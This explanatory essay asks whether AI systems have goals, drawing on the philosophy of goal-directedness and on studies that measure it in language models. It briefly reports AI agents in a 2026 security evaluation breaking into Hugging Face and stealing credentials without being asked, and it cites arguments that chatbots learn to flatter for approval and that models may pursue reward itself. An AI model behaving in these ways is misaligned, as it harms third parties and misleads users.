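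In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees with Drexler and argues that the word "goal" has two meanings. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that they take into every situation, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He writes that these systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

Readers objected that AI agents now work for much longer and mentioned a recent break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to one reader, they stole credentials and carried on over a weekend without human intervention. People had started these agents and given them a task, so in that sense Boudry is right that they didn't act unprompted. But nobody had asked them to break in. A system that starts only when asked may still go on to do things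 that the person who asked would never have approved.

Fortnow's objection is more basic. He thinks a machine that only follows instructions can't have desires, however it behaves. Readers of Computational Complexity asked whether brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, simple processes can produce desires, and following instructions doesn't rule out having them. Fortnow himself worries that people will misuse AI or trust it too much, which could happen whether or not it wants anything.

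### Why planners pursue the wrong things

Better planning helps a system reach its target but doesn't make the target a good one. The robot's evaluator, for example, counts steps as if there were no walls. That count is correct in an open room, so a robot trained only in open rooms could learn to score tiles this way, and nobody would notice the flaw until the robot encountered a wall. Such a measure is a *proxy*, meaning that it tracks the intended outcome in familiar conditions but may not in others.

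Planning can make a bad proxy worse. Suppose the robot has learned to seek the dock's light, and someone puts a similar lamp behind a wall. A weak planner stops at the wall, while a stronger one gets around it and reaches the lamp. Both run out of power without being charged, but to an observer the stronger planner seems to want something more strongly.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the book's online companion, argues that evolution gave animals many wants of this kind. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter. This was long before any squirrel could understand winter or reproduction, so selection favoured the hiding itself. Studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. A squirrel that planned for the winter would presumably choose more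 memorable places.

In experiments, beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had silenced. This complicates the hypothetical example in *The Road to Wanting* of beavers stopping a leak by whatever means worked. Beavers may still be flexible about how they plug a hole, but they seem to respond to the sound rather than the leak.

Humans show that strong planning doesn't correct such targets. Our ancestors' taste for sugar led them to nutritious food, but the same taste now leads people to food that makes them ill. Birth control is a clearer example because it takes planning. People use an accurate model of how reproduction works to avoid the result that selection favoured. Alexander reports that knowing why evolution gave him a sex drive doesn't make him want as many descendants as possible. He would like children, but he doesn't want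 to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Training keeps whatever improves results soonest, and that may be a crude impulse. They think chatbots' tendency to flatter people began this way. In much of the training data, helping people and getting their approval look the same, so a model can learn to seek approval instead. Soares also argued in 2023 that a system needs some stable target to complete long tasks, but that this target need not be the one its developers had in mind.

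It is unclear how far the comparison with evolution holds. Targets can change with experience. Rats learn what a food is worth by eating it when hungry, and people sometimes eat differently after learning about nutrition. Developers can also test a model for mismatches and retrain it, whereas natural selection has no foresight. The examples therefore show that planning alone won't correct a wrong target, but they don't show how wrong an AI's target is likely to be. Drexler rejects the idea that AI will have animal-like drives, but he also expects harm from systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want.

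### What "wanting" runs together

People on both sides of these disputes use "wanting" for at least three different things: steering round obstacles during a task, keeping the same target from one task to the next, and starting to act without being asked. These often occur together in animals, but each can occur without the others.

| | Steers round obstacles within a task | Keeps its target across tasks | Acts unprompted |
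|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Navigation app | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, but only in chess | No |
| Squirrel storing nuts | To some extent | Yes | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Often | Yes |

Planning mainly improves how well a system steers toward a goal within a task, and Soares's argument is convincing for that kind of wanting. But planning doesn't give a system a lasting target or make it act unprompted. A thermostat keeps its target and acts unprompted without any planning, while a navigation app plans well and does neither.

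A new request can replace a target that came from an earlier one, but a target that training has built into the weights may stay the same whatever the user asks for. Even one of Soares's critics thought this likely in some cases. A system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to pursue reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it. The cause would then be the variety of its training more than the length of its tasks or how far ahead it plans.

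Acting unprompted takes the least intelligence of the three. Anyone can run a model in a loop that repeatedly prompts it to continue, or give it a standing job such as answering email. Chai and Railton list autonomy separately from planning among their seven capacities of an agent, each of which comes in degrees. They note that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, but they don't think the concept of agency requires this.

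Customers will probably pay for more persistence within tasks, but it is less clear whether they will pay for lasting targets. A couple who hire a wedding planner want the planner to find another florist if the first one cancels, but not to start settling family quarrels to make the seating easier.

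## When is behaviour genuinely goal-directed?

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau shows how easily people can tell that a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and a pendulum coming to rest doesn't. It is much harder to say what the difference is. If it is a matter of degree, each small gain in planning ability could make a system more goal-directed. But if it depends on a particular feature, planning may not supply it.

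### Judging by behaviour

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow propose studying any object through its output, meaning the changes it makes to its surroundings, and how that output depends on outside events. An observer can do this without knowing what the object thinks, or whether it thinks.

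Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed this approach over the following decades. As Tugby (2024) summarises their account in *The property of goal-directedness*, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour shows plasticity and persistence with respect to some outcome. Plasticity means reaching the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means correcting course after a disturbance. A falcon hunting in a field shows both, because it can start from anywhere in the field and changes direction when its prey does.

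This account is attractive because it explains goals without mentioning purposes or desires, or supposing that the future causes the present. It applies equally to a falcon, a heat-seeking missile and the mechanism that keeps human blood at about 90% water. It also doesn't depend on how a system originated. If an engineer designs a weapon to hit tanks but it reliably homes in on bystanders, its behaviour counts as directed at bystanders.

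A marble in a bowl is an awkward case for the behavioural account. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point and rolls back if nudged, so it seems to be both plastic and persistent. Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to exclude it by adding a requirement called orthogonality, which says roughly that the correction must be able to vary independently of the disturbance. A heater can stay off in a cold room if someone disconnects it, whereas the marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. But someone could also flatten the bowl, which looks a lot like disconnecting the heater. Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure and thinks no version of the behavioural account has excluded the marble while also solving the account's other problems.

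One of those problems is failure. A machine with badly adjusted feedback may overshoot its target every time and never settle on it. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Both seem to be aiming at something, but we can't identify their targets using an account based on observed success.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler illustrated this problem in 1963 with a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. The cat is presumably trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. Since it catches neither, its behaviour doesn't show which one it is after.

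### What the cat would have done

An obvious way to repair the behavioural account is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. On this view, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have adjusted its movements as necessary and caught it. Philosophers call such statements about what would have happened *counterfactuals*. Tugby thinks they are the best defence of the behavioural account, but he doubts that they succeed.

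He compares goals with dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, just as a cat can hunt without catching anything. Philosophers have tried for decades to define dispositions by counterfactuals, and each attempt has met new counterexamples. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

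The same problem arises with the cat. Suppose its owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget about the mouse. Before the offer, it was still trying to catch a mouse. People can lose their goals in this way too. Someone may intend to open a door but give up when they see an intimidating lock.

For dispositions, the philosopher David Lewis suggested avoiding such cases by considering only situations where the relevant internal properties stay the same for long enough. For the cat, this would mean holding its hunger and its interest in mice fixed. But this doesn't rule out outside interference. Imagine a bird of prey that always misses a killing blow because its victims cast confusing shadows. Nothing inside the bird changes, but it would never kill its prey, however many chances it had, and its behaviour would wrongly suggest that it only meant to wound.

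We can also attribute too many goals to an animal if we rely on counterfactuals. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it is crouching there to get cream.

If we say that a cat is hunting mice when it would catch one without interference, we have to define interference. A complete list of obstacles and distractions would be endless. If we instead count anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement becomes true of everything, because even a stone would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

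Tugby mentions a more promising proposal, which is to judge dispositions by the proportion of relevant situations in which the result would occur. This would allow for occasional interference, but it wouldn't obviously identify the right goal. If the cat would catch a mouse in 60 of 100 possible situations and reach a bowl of cream in 95, the proportion is high for both and higher for the cream.

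Tugby suggests that we stop trying to reduce goals to anything simpler and instead treat goal-directedness as a real disposition, or "power", of certain complex systems. The counterfactuals would be symptoms of this power. The cat could have the power to pursue mice even if no mouse ever came. This view handles failure well, and because dispositions come in degrees, goal-directedness could too. Tugby acknowledges that the view has trouble with goals that are impossible to achieve, and that with a low enough threshold almost any power might count as goal-directed. The view also provides no new way to find out which goal the cat has, so we would still have to watch the cat or look inside it.

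### Guidance from outside

In field theory, plasticity and persistence are still the signs of a goal, but their cause lies outside the system. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that something larger surrounds the system and guides it. They call this a field. Sea turtles, for example, return to the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. Because the field is everywhere, it can guide a turtle from any starting point, which accounts for plasticity, and put it back on course after a storm, which accounts for persistence.

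Their best evidence comes from dung beetles, which roll a ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles don't steal it. Some steer at night by the light of the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. The beetle's brain and muscles are essential to the journey, but they aren't enough to keep it on course without a view of the sky.

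Field theory treats the marble as a very simple, slightly goal-directed system because a gravitational field guides it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, suggest judging the degree of goal-directedness by how many levels of guidance are nested and how many such systems work side by side. The marble has one level, while a beetle has several because the sky guides the beetle and larger parts of its brain guide smaller ones. The beetle also has other systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

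Caribou are a harder case because they often migrate to get away from mosquitoes, and a mosquito is much smaller than a caribou. Babcock and McShea reply that the field is the whole mosquito population. At its summer peak in the Alaskan Arctic, this population weighs an estimated 96 million pounds (about 44 million kilograms) and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. The herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a bacterium follows a chemical gradient. This reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the word "field" can cover. Babcock and McShea admit that their concept is permissive, but say it is no more so than the concept of a mechanism.

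A more serious difficulty is that a field doesn't determine the destination. The Earth's magnetic field covers every beach in the world, so something in the turtle must make one beach its goal. The same is true of a planner, which can use one map to reach many places.

When a person walking to the post office stops to talk to a neighbour and then carries on, the desire to post a letter has lasted through the interruption. McShea and Babcock propose that this desire is a widespread pattern of brain activity that surrounds and guides the smaller systems for thought and movement. They call the idea speculative, and know of nothing in neurobiology that contradicts it but also of no positive evidence for it.

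In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea use this idea to separate having a goal from being an agent. Suppose a current carries one swimmer out to sea, while another swims out to escape some noisy children. A field guides both away from the shore, so field theory counts both movements as goal-directed. But only the second swimmer acts as an agent in moving away, because the main guidance comes from within. On this view, a rock falling down a well has a very simple goal and no agency, while a bacterium swimming towards food has a little of both. The ordinary idea of wanting something is closer to this notion of agency than to field theory's notion of a goal.

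### Programs and representations

Looking inside the system could also solve the problem of the cat. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process was goal-directed if an evolved program guided it to an endpoint. He used "program" mainly to mean instructions in the genes. Some programs were "closed", with everything fixed in advance, while others were "open" and could change through learning. Since the program exists before the behaviour starts, the future doesn't have to cause the behaviour. The salmon's program can also guide it towards a stream that is no longer there.

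Mayr distinguishes having a goal from having an evolutionary function. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they are a structure and not an activity. Even an activity can have a goal that differs from the advantage it brings. Tiny water animals called plankton move up and down each day in response to light. One could say their goal is to stay at a constant light level, but the advantage is probably that they avoid predators. They can pursue one thing because it used to bring about another, like squirrels that hide nuts without planning for winter.

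Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He also pointed out that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without ever seeing a program. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how people recognise something can differ from what makes it what it is. His own worry is that genes do not work much like a list of instructions, since what they do depends heavily on conditions in and around the cell. Calling the program "open" doesn't help much if the program is still supposed to start the process.

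Okasha prefers to replace the program with an inner representation of the goal. The system has an internal state that stands for the outcome, compares that outcome with its actual situation, and acts to reduce the difference. The representation needn't be conscious, but it must help cause the behaviour. He thinks this is the most promising account of goal-directedness, if goal-directedness is a real feature of the world.

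On this account, the cat is after a mouse if a representation of a mouse keeps it crouching at the hole, regardless of how it would respond to cream. The account also covers easily distracted people. Someone who sets out to write an article and gives up after ten minutes isn't persistent, but they had a goal while they were writing.

Simple systems are the main difficulty for the view that goal-directed behaviour requires a representation of the goal. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog despite disturbances, and Nagel considered this a clear case of a goal-directed process. To include it, someone would have to argue that the tadpole's genes represent a frog. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations of their goals. Okasha replies that the evidence should decide, and that if the processes people usually call goal-directed do not all represent their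 goals, they were never a single natural kind.

It is also unclear what a planner has to represent. The robot that looked for its charging dock stored no picture of itself there, only an evaluator that scored tiles by their distance from the dock. The evaluator seems to be enough, because changing it to measure distance from another tile would send the robot there instead. Researchers can test for such a representation by altering it and seeing whether behaviour changes in the expected way, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans in the Sokoban network. This makes the representational account easier to apply to artificial networks than to most animals.

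### Real goals and as-if goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a sharp line between systems that really have goals and systems that only behave as if they do. What he called the *intentional stance* means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. One can take this stance towards anything, so what matters is whether it is useful.

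It is often useful to assume that an animal has a goal. When a predator approaches, a piping plover may drag its wing as though it were broken and lead the predator away from its chicks. The display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves. We would expect this if we assumed that the bird wanted to draw the predator away, but not if we thought the display was a fixed reflex.

However, a useful description of an animal's behaviour doesn't always reveal what the animal is doing. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. Okasha says that biologists can usefully describe the workers as wanting the queen's offspring to be reared instead, because that is the evolutionary advantage of the behaviour. But he thinks the bee has no such desire and is only responding to its hormones. A defender of Dennett can answer that this description is useful for explaining how the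 behaviour evolved, but would soon become less useful for predicting how a particular bee would respond to an unusual situation.

The stance also works badly when parts of a system work toward different goals. The liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself there, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. During the day, the ant looks for food like any other ant. No single goal explains both behaviours, because the climbing serves the parasite. Okasha's point is about evolution, but a mind that combines a planner with strong habits could pose a milder version of this problem.

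Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between behaviour that is genuinely goal-directed and behaviour that isn't, since most biological traits come in degrees. He adds that there can still be clear cases on both sides. If there were a difference between real goals and perfect imitations of them, no experiment on behaviour could detect it.

He also considers the more sceptical possibility that people project goals onto nature. Growing a limb, finding a stream and writing an article work in different ways, and understanding one does not help biologists understand the others. Perhaps we group them together only because they all remind us of a person trying to do something. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and scientists may do this too.

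This explains well why a thermostat can seem to want a warm house, but it can't explain every goal, because people who project their own goals onto other things must have some to project. Okasha thinks that many goal attributions may be projections, but that some animals probably do act on inner representations of what they want, since people do and other animals have similar brains. The ethologist David McFarland went further and argued that even human goals are an illusion that natural selection has given us. He seems to have thought this because he didn't believe in mental representations at all.

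In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs, because having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that understanding requires language. On his view, a creature without beliefs can't have desires or intentions either. A dog that barks up the wrong tree therefore doesn't literally think the cat is there, because it has no beliefs at all.

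Davidson's view explains why it is hard to say exactly what an animal believes. But it would also mean that a plover never tries to protect its chicks and that a baby never tries to reach a toy. Okasha gives little weight to such arguments, which rest on reasoning about concepts instead of evidence about animals. A follower of Davidson could reply that animals and babies have something simpler than beliefs and desires. That may be true, but the simpler thing could still include a world model, an outcome evaluator and a search.

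### Goals that matter to the system

None of these accounts requires that success or failure make any difference to the system itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, think this requirement is missing. Living things have to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for them. Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea from the body to behaviour. An animal's habits support one another and grow stronger with use. It takes a whole network of habits, not just one, to give an animal goals of its own, because the network forms an identity that the animal can maintain or lose. Particular goals, such as getting a drink, are part of the effort to maintain that identity.

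Barandiaran and Rama consider an action from start to end. To be goal-directed, it has to begin with some relation to the goal. A person who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it, although they do bend down to pick it up. The action also has to adjust to disturbances and use other methods when something blocks the way. These conditions resemble the behavioural account, but Barandiaran and Rama add others about how the action ends. After a success, the system should stop and move on to something else. After a failure, it should try again in a better way, try something different, or give up for a reason that makes sense given its other goals.

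Repeating an action blindly counts against having a goal. Barandiaran and Rama mention a faulty washing machine that runs the same program over and over, and a shocked soldier who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun. But repetition can be sensible, as when someone knocks several times on a door.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. Babies look at the people around them more after the failed search, and researchers have told the pair that some then search at B. Because the failure has these consequences, Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the baby was trying to find the toy and went about it wrongly, even though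 the reach looks like an overtrained habit.

Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as something like the low points of a landscape that changes as the animal acts, and changes again once the animal has reached a goal. This account avoids the mistake, easy to make about the marble, of treating a goal as simply the state in which a system ends up. If that were what a goal is, every animal's goal would be to die, and no system could ever fail.

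People who sacrifice themselves for others are probably the hardest case. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a child isn't maintaining their own body. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that such people are preserving their identity as parents or firefighters, because the account requires them to maintain an organised way of behaving. But if almost any deliberate act can count as preserving some identity, the requirement rules out very little in humans.

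This account rules out much more in machines. Barandiaran and Rama say that artefacts may be goal-directed in a weak sense, following paths to endpoints that their designers or users chose, but they lack purposes of their own. A robot that stops when it has finished may do so only because someone told it to stop there. McShea and Babcock object that accounts of this type concentrate on how a system keeps itself going, whereas an embryo or a person with an ambition is trying to become something new.

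### Four cases

Four examples show how much these accounts differ: a basic thermostat with a bimetallic strip; a rat that, from overtrained habit, keeps pressing a lever for food it would now refuse to eat; the network that learned to plan in Sokoban; and a person walking to the post office with a letter. None of these philosophers discusses the Sokoban network, so the answers for it are inferred from their definitions.

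| Account | Thermostat | Rat with an overtrained habit | Sokoban network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes | Yes, towards pressing the lever | Yes, in the game | Yes |
| Field | Slightly | To some degree | Unclear | To a high degree |
| Program | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Representational | No | Not towards the food | Probably | Yes |
| Intentional stance | Barely useful | Useful until the food changes | Useful in the game | Useful |
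| Projection | Only in our eyes | Perhaps only in our eyes | Undecided | Yes |
| Davidson | No | No | No | Yes |
| Organismic | No | Not towards the food | No | Yes |

The thermostat fits the behavioural account but fails the representational test, because its strip stores no target to compare with the temperature. A digital thermostat that stores "70°F" and subtracts the current reading from it might pass, even though it heats the house in the same way. This difference is a slight problem for the representational account if goals are supposed to matter, but it follows from judging systems by their internal workings.

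The rat is more informative. It will reach the lever from anywhere in the cage and walk round an obstacle to get there, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to pressing. Yet the pressing fails Dickinson's test for a goal-directed action. The representational account can explain this, because the rat may represent where the lever is without its actions being guided by a representation of the food as worth having. Barandiaran and Rama suggest that a bare habit's only goal is to repeat itself. On that view too, the rat would be pursuing the pressing rather than the food.

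The Sokoban network shifts the argument from behaviour to what counts as having a goal of one's own. On the representational account, the network probably has goals within the game, because its internal representations of routes to the targets help determine its moves. Field theory is harder to apply because nothing like the Milky Way surrounds the network, although a defender might point to the board or to the pattern of activity across the network's layers. On the organismic account, the network has no goals of its own, because failing a puzzle doesn't affect its continued existence. It was trained on rewards, but now that training is over and the network is frozen, failures no longer change it.

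Everyone except McFarland agrees that the person taking a letter to the post office has a goal, but their reasons differ. The reasons are that the person finds another way if the road is closed, has the letter's delivery in mind, can say what they are doing, and is on an errand that has a place in the rest of their life. If the person walked to the old post office out of habit a week after it had moved, several of these reasons would not apply for part of the journey.

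### Degrees and thresholds

On the behavioural account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a system can cope with more or fewer disturbances. By this measure, the robot with the charging dock became more goal-directed each time deeper lookahead got it past a longer wall. But planning has no special importance on this account, since a good reflex or a well-designed thermostat could score as highly in its own surroundings.

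Dennett's view also allows degrees and gives planning a clearer role. Two switching temperatures completely describe a thermostat's behaviour, so attributing a goal to it saves no effort. The more situations a planner can handle, the longer a list of its reactions would be, and the more an observer gains by asking what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim fits this view best, because it is about how minds behave and how others can predict them. Researchers have since turned Dennett's idea into numerical measures.

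Goal-directedness also comes in degrees under field theory, but the degree depends on layers of guidance rather than lookahead depth. A system that planned 20 steps ahead with one simple search might therefore rank below a beetle that doesn't plan.

On the representational account, a system's behaviour becomes goal-directed when some inner state represents an outcome and helps to bring it about. Until then, the system only reacts to its surroundings. A system could cross this threshold gradually as its planning ability grows. It might form such representations on some occasions before it forms them reliably, as with the planned nouns in the Qwen language models.

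On the program view, a moth's instinctive behaviour would already count as goal-directed, so better planning doesn't change whether behaviour qualifies. Davidson's threshold is language, which a system that plans many steps ahead may lack. A language model does use language, but this doesn't establish that it has beliefs, because Davidson treated language as necessary for having them, not sufficient.

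In Barandiaran and Rama's view, better planning can help a living creature pursue its goals, but it can't give goals to a system that has nothing of its own to maintain. A simple robot that had to maintain its own network of habits might therefore be genuinely goal-directed even if it could hardly plan ahead, while the best chess program in the world would not be.

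## Can goal-directedness be measured by degree?

Dennett thought we should treat a system as having goals when this helps us predict what it does. Researchers can measure how much this helps by comparing predictions that assume a goal with predictions that don't.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) considers whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. A device reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead", while an agent does whatever best serves a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is borderline, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

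The observer compares the two descriptions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. The observer starts with even odds, then calculates how probable the behaviour would be under each description. If the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100 for an agent and 1 in 10,000 for a device, the probability that the system is an agent is about 99%.

The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was one of the balloons. A device chose each move based on its previous move and whatever was directly ahead. The table gives approximate odds, calculated from the published figures.

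| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds that an agent produced the path were higher for the roundabout path than for the direct one, even though the roundabout path was less efficient, because its balloon was hard to reach and a longer path provides more evidence. The odds therefore measure how confident an observer should be that the system has a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it.

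The odds also depend on what kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If the observer assumed that an agent would keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. If the observer allowed for an agent that could switch goals, they were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

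This method doesn't detect planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move-suggesting network, which plays Go well even without the search program. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its weights, which favours describing the network as an agent even if it only reacts.

### How well does a goal predict the choices?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the two labels with a score. It measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

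In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, can tell which, and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who predicted that the mouse would always go to the cheese would have called its mistakes impossible. The prediction therefore includes an adjustable level of competence, β, and makes the probability of each action proportional to:

e^(β × value of the action)

If β is 0, the predicted mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β for this mouse is about 0.69, which gives the side with the cheese a weight of 2 and the other side a weight of ½, or probabilities of 80% and 20%.

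The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same average for random guessing:

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The score is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Scores add up over several decisions, so the maximum for ten choices among four options is 13.9. Two systems can therefore be compared fairly only if they face the same decisions.

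A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, and that anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

They tested the score on a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they replaced more of the agent's best moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal, from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. The agent was as competent as before, but reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

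An observer who doesn't know the goal can instead search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. On the same grid, this version of the score stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal was. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so those squares appeared to be its whole goal.

The observer must also choose which outcomes could count as goals. If a language model's own words count, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the highest possible score, because its goal could be to write exactly those words. A system can also score low because nobody thought to measure the outcome it was pursuing.

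### Separating ability from aim

A score like this does not separate what a system is trying to do from how well it can do it. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell. It always heads for where it thinks the cheese is, and it is right 80% of the time. Another mouse always knows where the cheese is, but 40% of the time it ignores this knowledge and picks a side at random. Half of those random picks are right, so it also reaches the cheese 80% of the time. Both mice score 0.19, even though only the first is always trying to reach the cheese.

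Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Random choice finds the cheese half the time. The mouse with the poor nose therefore scores (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1, and the distractible mouse scores (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

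They applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with three to five virtual blocks of different heights. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an instrument that was typically off by about 10%. In another, it knew the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added the building itself, with a 20% chance that each action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last combined all of these.

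The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the steps separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it had in these tests.

Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring were too small to be sure they were real. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was only a step towards building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement specified for them, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

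Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers checked whether this explained the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models usually did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but not enough to bring it up to the level its abilities allowed. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

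The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But these models are now old, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often made up the environment's replies.

The method also assumes that the short tests bring out a system's full ability. If the distractible mouse were just as distracted during a smell test, an experimenter would put its ability at 80% and give it a score of 1. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have been pursuing a different goal. For example, developers often train models to be brief, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

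### A language model in a grid

Another way to separate ability from aim is to examine a system's beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square, one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

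The model made optimal moves less often as the grids became larger or more cluttered. In one analysis, the share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the layout of the problem rather than following a habit such as preferring to go right.

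The researchers then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In this setting, 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest went towards the key, so these detours made up about 2% of all moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. If so, its moves towards the key were much like a habit.

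Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and typically placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

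That figure needs some caution. Two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also accounted for slightly more of the model's moves overall than the recovered map did, at about 87% against 82.5%.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, though simply guessing that the model would keep heading for the goal should do better. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy rose to 66.5% for the first move but fell for longer sequences. The map also became harder to recover. The model seemed to go from a broad picture of the grid to a decision about its next step.

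It is less clear that the map and the plan guide the model's moves. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, but its choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Bush and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban network by changing its plan in a single layer, which is much stronger evidence that the plan affected its moves.

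### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system and cannot reveal a property the system has by itself.

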